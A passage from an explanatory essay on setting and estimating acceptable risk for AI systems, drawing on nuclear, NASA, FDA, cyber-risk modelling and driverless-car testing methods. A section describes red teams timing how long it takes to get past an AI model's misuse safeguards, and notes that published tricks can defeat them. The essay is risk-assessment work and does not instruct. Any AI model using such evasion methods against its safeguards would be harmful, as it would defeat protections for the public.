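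The NRC's guide also uses a marginal-risk test, since it concerns the increase from a change, but the NRC considers the plant's total risk too and makes the owner track the cumulative effect of earlier changes. An AI developer could copy this by measuring every release against a baseline with a fixed date. But many contributors add to the overall risk from AI, so a regulator or an industry body would have to keep the running total. A sensible combination would then be a ceiling on total risk, a duty to reduce risk further even below that ceiling, and a limit on how much risk any one release adds.

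### Adding up the risks

The same problem arises with the risks from a single model. *Open Problems* finds that developers tend to accept or reject each risk separately under their safety frameworks, which often include little or no guidance on how to judge the total risk.

Suppose a developer allows a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe from each of five sources, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. It estimates 0.9% for each, so all five pass. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 4.4% if the five are independent (1 − 0.991⁵), 0.9% if they would all happen together, and 4.5% if no two could happen in the same year. To know the total risk, the developer also has to work out how the separate risks are related.

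For NASA, Dezfuli and colleagues instead start from a limit on total risk and derive the limits for individual risks from it, so that if each individual risk is tolerable, there is reason to believe the total is too. With a 1% limit on the total and five separate risks, each would get about 0.2%, and the developer's model would fail on all five. They also distinguish between risks that can defeat an objective on their own, such as the loss of a crew, and risks that do so only in combination, such as a cost overrun. AI poses both kinds. A single engineered pandemic would be a catastrophe, while a loss of public trust might build up from many small deceptions.

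Adding risks together requires a common unit, and there is no obvious one for deaths, stolen money and discrimination. A developer could add up the risks that are measurable in deaths and set separate limits for the others. *Open Problems* does not settle whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. An unacceptable risk to life, at least, should do so, because otherwise a developer could offset a serious danger by improving something unrelated.

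Risk managers sometimes accept a new risk if the operator has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere, a principle called "globally at least equivalent". The NRC is stricter. It says an owner who combines several changes in one request should not offset a higher risk from fairly common events with a lower risk from rare ones, such as earthquakes. It also warns that analysts often estimate minor hazards more pessimistically than major ones, so a total can mix figures of very different quality. The NRC is still working on how much risk is acceptable, and in August 2026 it asked for comments on a draft guide, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026).

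AI developers also often leave out a safety margin, although the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for one. A margin is useful because a model may become more capable after its assessment, testers may have missed some of its capabilities, and users may get round its safeguards. NASA adds an allowance for unknown and underappreciated risks to its estimate. If the limit is 1%, a model with an estimated risk of 0.8% passes. But if the developer thinks overlooked scenarios could add half as much again, the total is 1.2% and the model fails. The size of the allowance is a judgement, but a developer who leaves it out is assuming that overlooked risks add nothing.

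### What carries over to learned models

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five industries combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for other events. Touzet and colleagues argue that AI should do the same, but that current models can't offer such guarantees.

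Part of the reason is that there is little historical data. The NRC also has little or no direct data on reactor core damage, because it is so rare. Its analysts can still predict how often it will happen, because they have records of pump failures and power cuts, and the plant's design shows which combinations would lead to damage. For a learned model, analysts have neither the records nor the design. Touzet and colleagues point out that developers fit billions of numbers to data and have no complete blueprint of how the result works. Capability scores supply only some of the inputs to a risk estimate, and the rest usually have to come from experts.

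Models also change after launch, as developers update them and customers connect them to new tools, so a risk estimate made at launch may soon be out of date. The NRC wants a nuclear plant's risk estimate to match the plant as built and operated. Its procedure for licence changes carries over well to AI, because a developer can treat each significant update the same way, estimating the risk it adds and recording the running total.

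Defence in depth carries over less completely. Suppose a dangerous request has to get past three filters, each of which misses 10% of such requests. If their failures are independent, 1 request in 1,000 gets through. If the filters are similar models trained on similar data, a trick that gets past one will probably get past the others, and as many as 1 request in 10 could get through. The NRC looks for independence and diversity between protective systems for this reason. It also prefers engineered features to procedures, but many AI safeguards, such as usage policies and human review, are procedures.

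Monitoring should be easier for AI than for reactors, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can log every use. But if it releases the model for anyone to download, it can't log what people do with their copies or recall them.

### The FDA's credibility framework

A regulator can also grade how much evidence a model needs without estimating the probability of harm. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a framework of this kind as draft guidance in January 2025. It covers AI models whose output a company uses as evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not models used only to discover drugs.

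The company rates the model on **model influence** (how much its output counts compared with the other evidence on the same question) and **decision consequence** (how serious the results of a wrong decision would be). Together they determine the model's risk, and the FDA expects stronger evidence when the risk is higher.

In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, so patients in earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company developing it now wants to use a model to pick out low-risk patients who can go home. If the company relies on the model alone, both the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision are high. In another example, a model checks whether vials contain the right amount of a drug. A wrong amount could still hurt someone, but the company also tests samples before releasing a batch, so the model has less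 influence and its overall risk is medium.

The framework has seven steps:

1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning exactly what the model will do.
3. Rate the model's risk.
4. Plan how to establish that its output is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

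The FDA's framework sets no numerical limit, so it does not settle how much risk is acceptable. Two companies could also rate the same model differently, which is one reason the FDA encourages them to discuss their ratings with the agency early. The framework relies on a precise context of use, which a drug company can supply but the developer of a general-purpose model usually can't. A firm that builds a product on such a model could apply the framework's steps to that product.

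If the model falls short at the last step, the company can test it more rigorously, add controls, change the model or give up the proposed use. It can also reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence. A hospital could do this with its scan reader by having a radiologist read every unflagged scan the same day. This works only if the radiologist reads those scans as carefully as before.

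## Where do the probabilities come from for a general-purpose model?

An acceptance limit is useful only if someone can estimate the risk to compare with it, and small errors in the estimate can reverse a decision. The hospital estimated a 10% chance that the scan reader would not work locally, which made deploying it worth +8 units a year. If the right figure is 20%, deploying it is worth −4 units a year, and the hospital should not deploy it. The decision threshold is about 17%, so underestimating the chance by about seven points is enough to reverse the decision.

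The hospital can at least check its figure against studies of similar tools, or run the tool on its own scans without acting on the results. The developer of a general-purpose model wants to know how likely it is that someone will use the model to cause a disaster, perhaps one that has never happened. Reactor analysts facing the same problem break the accident into steps and estimate the probability of each. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing the same for AI. A companion study from the same research organisation, SaferAI, tries the method on nine kinds of cyberattack (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*).

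### One attack, step by step

The cyber team began by combining types of attacker, target and method. They kept nine that were common or realistic, differed from each other, and seemed likely to get worse with AI. These range from amateurs sending fake invoices to a state's best hackers stealing missile designs.

The scenario they studied most closely is ransomware against small companies. About ten experienced criminals with roughly $1 million break into a firm of 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in its web software. They copy the firm's files, encrypt the originals, and demand a ransom that averages around $100,000.

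The **risk model** for this scenario multiplies four factors to get the expected damage per year:

number of groups × attempts per group per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

To estimate the chance of success, the team used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as gaining entry or moving from one computer to another. They kept the tactics whose failure would end the attack and multiplied together the chances of succeeding at each one, given success at the one before.

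Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 groups each make 40 attempts a year, and that an attack has five steps that each succeed half the time. All five steps succeed in 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, of attempts, so 4,000 attempts produce 125 successes. At $400,000 each, the damage is $50 million a year. Now suppose AI raises the success rate of each step from 50% to 60%, draws in 30 more groups, and lets every group make 50 attempts. The chance of success is now 7.8%, so 6,500 attempts produce about 505 successes and $202 million of damage. The risk has quadrupled, although no single input rose by more than 30%.

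The $152 million difference is the **uplift**. Because the factors multiply, the team divides the credit for an increase in proportion to the logarithm of each factor's growth. In this example, the better success rate accounts for 65% of the increase, the extra groups for 19% and the extra attempts for 16%. A security team could use this breakdown to decide where to spend its budget.

Estimating uplift requires an estimate of the damage attackers would do without AI. The team based this on police and government reports, security companies' data and past cases, mostly from before criminals used AI widely, and had an outside expert review each model. This part has the most data, but the data are poor because attackers say little about their failures and some victims conceal attacks or never notice them.

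### From a test score to a probability

To bring in the AI, the team needed a measurement of what it can do. They considered two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and rejected most because they used multiple-choice questions or had a language model grade the answers. They kept two:

- **Cybench** has 40 tasks from hacking competitions. The team ranked their difficulty by how long the fastest human team took.
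- **BountyBench** has 40 real security flaws for which companies had offered rewards. It has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the team had a language model rank the tasks in four ways, combined the rankings, and checked some of the result with an expert.

The researchers tied each uncertain factor to one of the two benchmarks. Nobody has data showing how a Cybench score changes a criminal's chance of breaking into a company, so they asked experts. A typical question was how likely a criminal group would be to complete a certain step of an attack if it had an AI that could solve every benchmark task up to a certain difficulty.

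The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For each answer, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two extremes. The study covered ten factors at five levels of difficulty, which gave fifty sets of estimates. The experts then discussed their disagreements in an online workshop run by superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and estimated everything again. This is a modified **Delphi study**, a common form of expert elicitation.

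The panel of nine is small, and the team calls it a convenience sample. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts, but it dealt with priorities among 24 broad kinds of AI risk. Far fewer people know enough about both AI and ransomware to estimate the individual steps of an attack.

This panel covered only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five imaginary experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked its estimates for implausible values.

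### Combining the estimates

The team represented each scenario as a **Bayesian network**, a diagram of uncertain quantities in which arrows show what depends on what. Arrows lead from the benchmark scores at the top to the chance of success at each step, the number of groups and the other factors, and from those to the yearly damage.

A computer then simulates the network many times. In each run it picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values together. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is.

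Using one expert's estimates throughout each run matters because an expert who expects many attacks may also expect a larger share of them to succeed. Suppose one expert predicts 1,000 attacks with a 1% success rate, and another predicts 10,000 with a 10% rate. They expect 10 and 1,000 successes, an average of 505. If each run drew the number of attacks and the success rate independently, the average would fall to 302.5, and the second expert's scenario would come up in a quarter of runs instead of half.

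With the best AI available in autumn 2025, the estimated damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and the increase was largest for phishing by amateurs. The estimates rose again for an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. No single factor explained most of the increases.

In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated damage fell. The language model's explanation was that current AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers, which is possible. But part of the fall came from how the language model expressed its uncertainty. For quantities such as damage, the team used a distribution whose mean is

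(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

If the baseline has a lowest value of 1, a best guess of 2 and a highest value of 21, its mean is 5. If an estimator keeps the best guess but narrows the range to 1–3, the mean falls to 2. This cuts the estimated damage by 60%, though nobody has said that attacks will do less damage. The language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, so the team's models can show AI reducing risk for this reason alone.

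The small-company scenario is the only one where the team could compare the language model with people. The model's estimates of the chances of success were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups, were up to 70% lower. If all three quantities were 70% lower than the human estimates, the total would be 0.3³, or about 3%, of the human figure. The actual gap was smaller, but in places the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the language model's.

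That is a serious problem for the other eight scenarios, which have no human estimates. The team warns against using the exact numbers for decisions, but thinks the results can help rank risks. Even a ranking would be reliable only if the language model underestimated every scenario by a similar proportion, which one comparison can't show.

### Objections to the cyber models

Two benchmarks represent everything an AI can do to help an attacker. Neither tests social engineering, which means tricking people into handing over money or passwords, but the largest increase was in the phishing scenario, which depends on it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this gap but reply that the best alternative, an experiment comparing attackers with and without AI, is expensive and sometimes impossible, since nobody can recruit a state's top hackers for a trial. Such an experiment also can't test an AI that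 doesn't exist yet, whereas researchers can ask experts about any benchmark score. Murray and colleagues would like to tie each factor to several benchmarks, but the number of estimates needed grows quickly. Two benchmarks with five levels each have 25 combinations, so ten factors would need 250 sets of estimates instead of 50.

A change in a benchmark score also need not mean a proportional change in harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, notes that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm it does. The expert panel's job is to convert scores into harm, but its members disagreed widely, especially about quantities and the hardest tasks. One gave a figure a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. Experts whose estimates are far from everyone else's should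 also give wider ranges, but some hardly did. The correlation between an estimate's distance from the others and the width of its range was between 0.08 and 0.8, with an average of 0.38.

The team replies that publishing numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree, which they can't do with a verdict of "high risk". This is a good reason to publish the estimates, though it doesn't make them accurate.

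It might be better to ask experts directly for the total damage, because they could allow for effects the multiplication leaves out. For example, criminals make more attempts when an attack pays well, and companies spend more on security when attacks become common. The cyber models hold defences fixed because the team expects attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. But experts who estimate a total may be imagining different attacks, and the total doesn't show which step to guard. It is sensible to ask for both the total and the separate factors, and to investigate when the two results differ.

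*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts about such models. One problem it discusses is that most models treat their inputs as independent. Five inputs form ten pairs that could be related, and ten inputs form 45, so estimating every relationship soon becomes impractical.

Ignoring the relationships between steps can cause a large error. Suppose half the criminal groups are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate at each step is 50%, and 0.5⁵ is again 3.1%. But the skilled groups complete all five steps 59% of the time and the others almost never do, so the true success rate is about 30%. The cyber team avoids some of this error by asking experts for the chance of success at each step given success at the step before, which gives 23%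 here. This works only if the experts remember that the groups that succeeded at the step before are mostly skilled.

Jackson and colleagues also warn that as criminals use AI for more of their work, there will be fewer attacks without AI to serve as a baseline, and experiments with recruited participants may become the only way to measure uplift.

They compare the cyber team's approach with one of their own, which gives up some detail about particular attacks to represent the wider situation, including defences. Theirs is also a Bayesian network, but it is built to estimate the chance that a threat crosses a limit a regulator cares about. The arrows in a standard Bayesian network can't form loops, so it can't show attackers and defenders responding to each other over time. It can also need a great many probabilities. A yes-or-no variable that depends on ten others needs 1,024. The workshop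 reached no agreement on which structure suits which risk.

### When the benchmark fills up

In the autumn of 2025, the best Cybench result the cyber team used was 55% of tasks solved. By July 2026 the best models solved about 93%, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) excluded the benchmark when applying the same method to set common limits for AI companies. The cyber team had looked for benchmarks with room for improvement so that its own models would last, but within a year one of the two had little room left.

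Anterola and colleagues tested models on a simulated company network, in which an attack takes 32 steps. This test is closer to what a risk model needs because it covers the whole attack. No model released before April 2026 had completed it, but two models released that month have. With a budget of 100 million tokens (chunks of text) per run, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. An earlier report, from April, listed only 3 successes for Mythos Preview.

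Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the true success rate. Two successes in ten are compatible with any rate between about 3% and 56%. The results also improved as budgets increased, with no sign of levelling off, so a model that fails every run might succeed for a user with a larger budget.

Anterola and colleagues then estimated that giving the public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in damage from cyberattacks. Few of the inputs were measured. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They used their own judgment to divide that total among ten kinds of attack and to set how much AI would help with each, and they call these choices "author-calibrated priors".

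They compared the result with $1 billion, the amount of damage from a single incident that counts as catastrophic under a California law. (The comparison is loose, because their figure adds up many small crimes over a year.) The conclusion that public access exceeds this mark survives large changes in the inputs:

| Change to the estimate | Added damage per year |
|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
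| Defenders' own use of AI cancels half the added damage from phishing and other cheap mass attacks | $43.1 billion |
| Defenders cancel all of it | $18.3 billion |
| World cybercrime costs $100 billion, the low end of the range | $13.6 billion |

They also considered giving access only to vetted customers. To stay under $1 billion, vetting and monitoring would have to cut the added damage to about 1.5% of what public access would cause, and they had no data on whether any real scheme does that. Their central estimate is under the limit, but it goes over if world cybercrime is near the top of its range. The method could therefore be used to judge public access, but not vetted access, which most companies would ask about next.

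They gave no number for biological weapons. Some stages of making a weapon depend mainly on information, which tests of language models cover fairly well. Later stages depend on materials and hands-on skill, and have no agreed tests for AI. A figure calculated by multiplying all the stages together would have been mostly guesswork, and they were right to leave it out.

### Broad coverage with rough numbers

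Murray and colleagues say their method can't handle a new kind of attack, because it has no baseline and perhaps nobody has thought of it. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, focus on finding risks that other assessments miss, and accept less precision to do so. They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

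In this method, an assessor starts with a list of an AI system's features in four groups: its capabilities, its knowledge of sensitive fields, its tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They take one feature at a time and ask what harm would become possible if it were as strong as it plausibly could be while the others stayed the same. They consider harm the system could do by being good at something as well as harm it could do by mistake, and then look at combinations of features.

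For each danger, the assessor traces a path from the system to the harm, then works backwards from the harm to what would have to be true of the system. They then choose one band for the harm's likelihood and another for its severity. The bands typically span a factor of ten and come with reference examples to help assessors apply them consistently. A workbook collects the ratings into a report card.

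Assessors use results from benchmarks and other tests as evidence, but the bands are judgements. Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to write down the reasons and assumptions behind each band, so a reviewer can at least find the weak points.

As with acceptance limits, a rough figure can settle a decision if the threshold lies outside the band. A band of 1% to 10% for the probability that the scan reader is bad would settle the hospital's decision, but a band of 10% to 100% would not. Bands are less useful when an assessor has to multiply several of them, because three bands that each span a factor of ten can give a total that spans a factor of a thousand.

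### Estimating what safeguards achieve

The cyber models assume that attackers can use everything the AI is capable of, because determined people can still get round developers' safeguards. A developer deciding whether to release a safeguarded model needs to know how much those safeguards help. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how an imaginary developer could estimate this. A **safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Touzet and colleagues argue that risk models should supply evidence to safety cases, as happens in this example.

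The risk model concerns novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who try to cause large-scale harm. It measures safeguards by how much they slow these novices down. The developer pays a **red team**, people who try to defeat the safeguards, to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and records how long they take. If a red-teamer's account would be banned, the developer adds the time needed to get a new one.

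The risk without the AI, with an unprotected AI, or with a safeguarded one is

attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

The average is over how long different novices keep trying. Safeguards change only the last factor. Suppose a novice could make a certain number of requests to an unprotected AI in 45 days, and would need another 45 days to get the same requests past the safeguards. That novice would have the same chance of success after 90 days with the safeguarded AI as after 45 days with the unprotected one.

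Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten novices a year make a serious attempt. Eight give up after 30 days and two after 90. Getting past the safeguards doubles the time everything takes.

| | Chance of success after 30 days | Chance of success after 90 days | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0% | 1% | 0.02 |
| Unprotected AI | 1% | 5% | 0.18 |
| Safeguarded AI | 0% | 2% | 0.04 |

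The unprotected AI adds 0.16 successes a year and the safeguarded one adds 0.02, so the safeguards remove seven-eighths of the uplift. If the developer's limit is 0.05, the safeguarded AI passes.

If there are 100 attempts a year instead of ten, however, the safeguarded AI adds 0.2 and fails. The red team's work does not help estimate the number of attempts. Experts have to guess how many people will try, how long they will persist and how much damage a success would do. They also estimate the success rates, with help from tests of the unprotected AI. Only the time needed to evade the safeguards comes directly from an experiment, and the developer still has to extrapolate to people who try for longer than the red team did.

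The measured part can also change suddenly. If someone publishes a trick that defeats all the safeguards at once, the uplift goes back towards 0.16. Clymer and colleagues simulate this, and in their example the risk takes three months to exceed the limit because novices need time to make progress. A developer who keeps testing and can restrict access within a month would therefore act in time, but not against attacks that take only a few days.

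Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Some of its assumptions are false, such as that AI affects the risk only by saving time, but they argue that a developer can choose values that err on the side of caution. Too much caution, however, can rule out useful tools. A hospital that rounded its 10% up to 20% to be safe would reject a tool worth 8 units a year. If every input in a long multiplication is pessimistic, the result may be hundreds of times too high, and Clymer and colleagues warn that such evaluations could be "crying wolf".

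### How good does the estimate have to be?

The four approaches rely on judgement at different points.

| Approach | Measured | Judged |
|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues, cyberattacks | Benchmark scores, and some of the damage without AI | What each score means for attackers |
| Anterola and colleagues, common limits | Complete attacks on a simulated network, and roughly the cost of cybercrime | How much AI adds to each kind of attack, and how much restricting access helps |
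| Wisakanto and colleagues, broad assessment | Any test results the assessor has | The bands for likelihood and severity |
| Clymer and colleagues, safeguards | Time needed to get past the safeguards | Number of attempts, persistence and damage |

All of them need frequent revision. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says maps of how attackers might use AI need regular updates because threats change quickly.

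Sensitivity analysis, which the hospital could use on its weights for safety and benefit, also helps a developer find which of these judgements to work on. In the example with novices, the safeguarded AI would fail only if there were more than 25 attempts per year. Experts who agree that the number is below ten therefore don't need to estimate it more precisely, but if they think it might be 100, a better estimate could change the decision.

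When experts continue to disagree, how the developer combines their answers can decide the result. Suppose the hospital asks four people how likely it is that the scan reader does not work locally. Three say 5% and one says 50%. Deploying is worth 14 units a year at the median, 5%, but only 0.5 at the average, 16.25%. If the fourth person had said 60%, the median would still be 5%, but the average would be 18.75%, at which deploying would lose the hospital 2.5 units a year.

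An expected-value calculation that gives the four people equal credence should use the average. The median does not reflect how worried the fourth person is. The human experts' estimates for ransomware were lopsided in the same way, with an average higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated results. A few high estimates therefore determine much of the expected damage, and a developer should find out what the people who made them know before deciding whether to include them.

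## How much can tests of a learned model show?

Most of the numbers in a risk model for rare disasters come from expert judgement. For more common failures, a developer can run the system many times and count how often it fails. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of trials and how closely they resemble real use.

### Counting failures

If a system fails on a fraction *p* of its uses, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure, so such a result is only weak evidence that a system fails less often than once in 1,000 uses.

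By convention, testers rule out any failure rate *p* that would produce a clean run of *n* tests less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is the **95% upper bound**. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

After 30,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If people use the system a million times a day, that rate would mean 100 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 3 million trials without a failure. A single failure in the 30,000 trials raises the bound to 1.6 in 10,000, and two failures raise it to 2.1 in 10,000.

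The bound is pessimistic, and an expected-value calculation needs an average. A tester who initially treats every failure rate as equally likely would estimate an average of about 1/*n* after *n* tests with no failures, a third of the bound. For the system above, that is about 33 failures a day. A regulator checking a limit may want the bound, but a developer who uses it as the average overstates the expected loss about threefold.

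The reliability of the hospital's silent run also depends on how many scans with a bleed it includes. Suppose a working scan reader finds 90% of bleeds and a failing one finds 80%. The hospital waits until it has seen 50 scans with a bleed and flags the tool if it misses eight or more. This rule would flag a working tool 12% of the time and a failing one 81% of the time, close to the false-alarm rate of 0.1 and the detection rate of 0.8 in the earlier calculations. At the Stockholm hospital, about one scan in 22 showed a bleed. At that rate, collecting 50 would take about 1,100 scans, or eleven weeks at 100 scans a week.

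| Bleeds in the test | Flag if the tool misses | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Value of the test (EVSI) | Value after the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 or more | 58% | 10% | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 8 or more | 81% | 12% | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 15 or more | 92% | 7% | 7.9 | 1.2 |

The longest test is the most accurate, but running it would leave the hospital without a probably useful tool for 22 weeks. The shortest test is nearly as good as the middle one.

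### How far must a car drive?

Driverless cars show how hard it is to prove that a failure is rare. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many test miles it would take to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate at least as low. The cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, a figure found by dividing 3 by the human rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

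Other questions need far more driving:

| What the test should establish, with 95% confidence | Miles, for deaths | Miles, for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million |

If *h* is the human rate and *r* is the car's, the last row comes from

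miles = *r* × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (*h* − *r*))²

where 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence and 0.842 to an 80% chance that the test detects a real improvement. Because the gap between the rates is squared, small improvements are very expensive to prove. Showing that the cars are 5% safer instead of 20% would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive their way to safety before releasing the cars. They recommended simulations, pilot studies and regulations that adapt as evidence comes in.

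Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so testers can estimate the injury rate with about a seventieth of the driving. But the rate of a common event is a good guide to the rate of a rare one only if the two rise and fall together. A car could have very few scrapes and still sometimes fail to see a lorry across the road. Some analysts have judged safety by how often a safety driver has to take over from the car, which Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) call misleading in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. As a car improves, its safety driver probably pays less attention and becomes worse at taking over when it matters, so takeovers can become less frequent even if the danger does not fall.

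Kalra and Paddock's figures don't account for anything engineers knew about the car before test driving began. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, include this knowledge using **conservative Bayesian inference**. The method needs little more than one prior statement, such as "I am 90% sure that these cars are at least 100 times safer than human drivers", whereas an ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a prior probability for every possible death rate, which nobody can justify in full. Many priors fit such a statement, and the method uses whichever one leaves the assessor least confident in the cars' safety after the test.

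If no one has died, the worst prior puts 90% on the cars being exactly 100 times safer and the other 10% on their being a hair worse than human drivers, because that kind of bad car is the hardest to expose. The odds that the cars are good enough start at 9 to 1. To be 95% confident, the assessor needs 19 to 1, so the clean miles have to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. If *g* is the death rate of a car 100 times safer than a human driver,

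miles = ln(target odds / prior odds) / (*h* − *g*) = ln(2.1) / (1.08 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million

This is a quarter of RAND's 275 million. But an assessor who started out only 10% sure would need 476 million, because the odds would have to rise by a factor of 171.

The reduction in miles comes entirely from the prior. The assessor was already 90% sure of something much stronger than the claim, so the 69 million miles only have to raise confidence in the claim from 90% to 95%. Zhao and colleagues argue for starting that high because a driverless car can have a separate safety system, such as one that brings it to a stop, which engineers can check by conventional means if it contains no learned parts. Most general-purpose models have nothing equivalent. The method also never supports a claim stronger than the prior statement, however many clean miles the cars drive.

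The conservative method's advantage becomes a disadvantage when people die during testing. Suppose 43 people die, and the assessor wants to be 95% confident that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers. The classical method needs about 5 billion miles, ordinary Bayesian priors need about 6.4 billion, and the conservative method needs 79 billion. Its worst-case prior now puts the 90% on cars that are almost perfect. Such cars would hardly ever kill anyone, so each death is strong evidence that the tested cars are not among them. Zhao and colleagues defend the extra miles on grounds of public safety. But 43 deaths in 79 billion miles is a twentieth of the human death rate, and an assessor who refused to accept the cars until then would leave people to die in ordinary crashes. With that many deaths on record, the assessor can rely on the data, and the worst-case prior does more harm than good.

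### Waymo's record

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. It reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly RAND's minimum. Its fleet of about 4,000 cars is forty times the size RAND assumed.

Federal crash reports from June 2025 to May 2026 include one death in a crash involving a Waymo car, which the tucson.com article *Data* describes. A motorcyclist ran into the back of the Waymo car and fell into the road, where another car hit the motorcyclist and drove off. RAND's method counts such deaths whoever was at fault. The reports cover only one year. If that was the only death in Waymo's 271 million miles, the 95% upper bound would be about 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate of 1.09, and any further death would raise it. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistical comparison of deaths.

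For injuries it has plenty. The table converts Waymo's published reductions into approximate counts, covering crashes on surface streets whoever caused them.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |

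The conclusion holds even though three crashes is a small number. If Waymo was lucky, its true average for that distance could plausibly be as high as about nine crashes, which would still be an 85% reduction.

The comparison depends on how many human crashes go unreported. Waymo assumes that the police never hear about 32% of injury crashes and raises the human rate to allow for it. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%.

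Automatic emergency braking probably doesn't explain most of Waymo's advantage over human drivers. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics think it does, because the average human drives an older car and may be distracted. But an insurance study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models. Emergency braking also mainly prevents a car from running into the one in front, while Waymo's largest reductions are in other kinds of crashes. Its injury crashes at intersections were 96% lower than for human drivers, and its front-to-rear injury crashes only 48% lower.

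Infobae also quotes Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, who says overall safety figures can be used as public relations and to play down unusual failures and embarrassing traffic jams. That criticism is harder to answer, because an average can improve while one kind of failure gets worse.

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, published an independent check, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. It covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only the crashes in federal reports that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower, a reduction almost the same as the one Waymo reported.

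Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 35% below the human rate in San Francisco, 71% below it in Los Angeles and 76% below it in Phoenix, but 4% above it in Austin. The trade magazine Collision Repair Mag notes that the Austin figure is based on about 555,000 miles. At the average human rate in the study, that distance would produce about two crashes, so one crash more or fewer would have changed the result substantially. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, with 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

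Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company. IIHS president David Harkey said the federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

RAND's conclusion about testing before release still holds, because Waymo collected most of this evidence while carrying passengers. The figures show that the cars already on the road have been much safer than human drivers in those cities. Waymo uses a separate process to decide whether each new version is ready.

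### When use differs from the test

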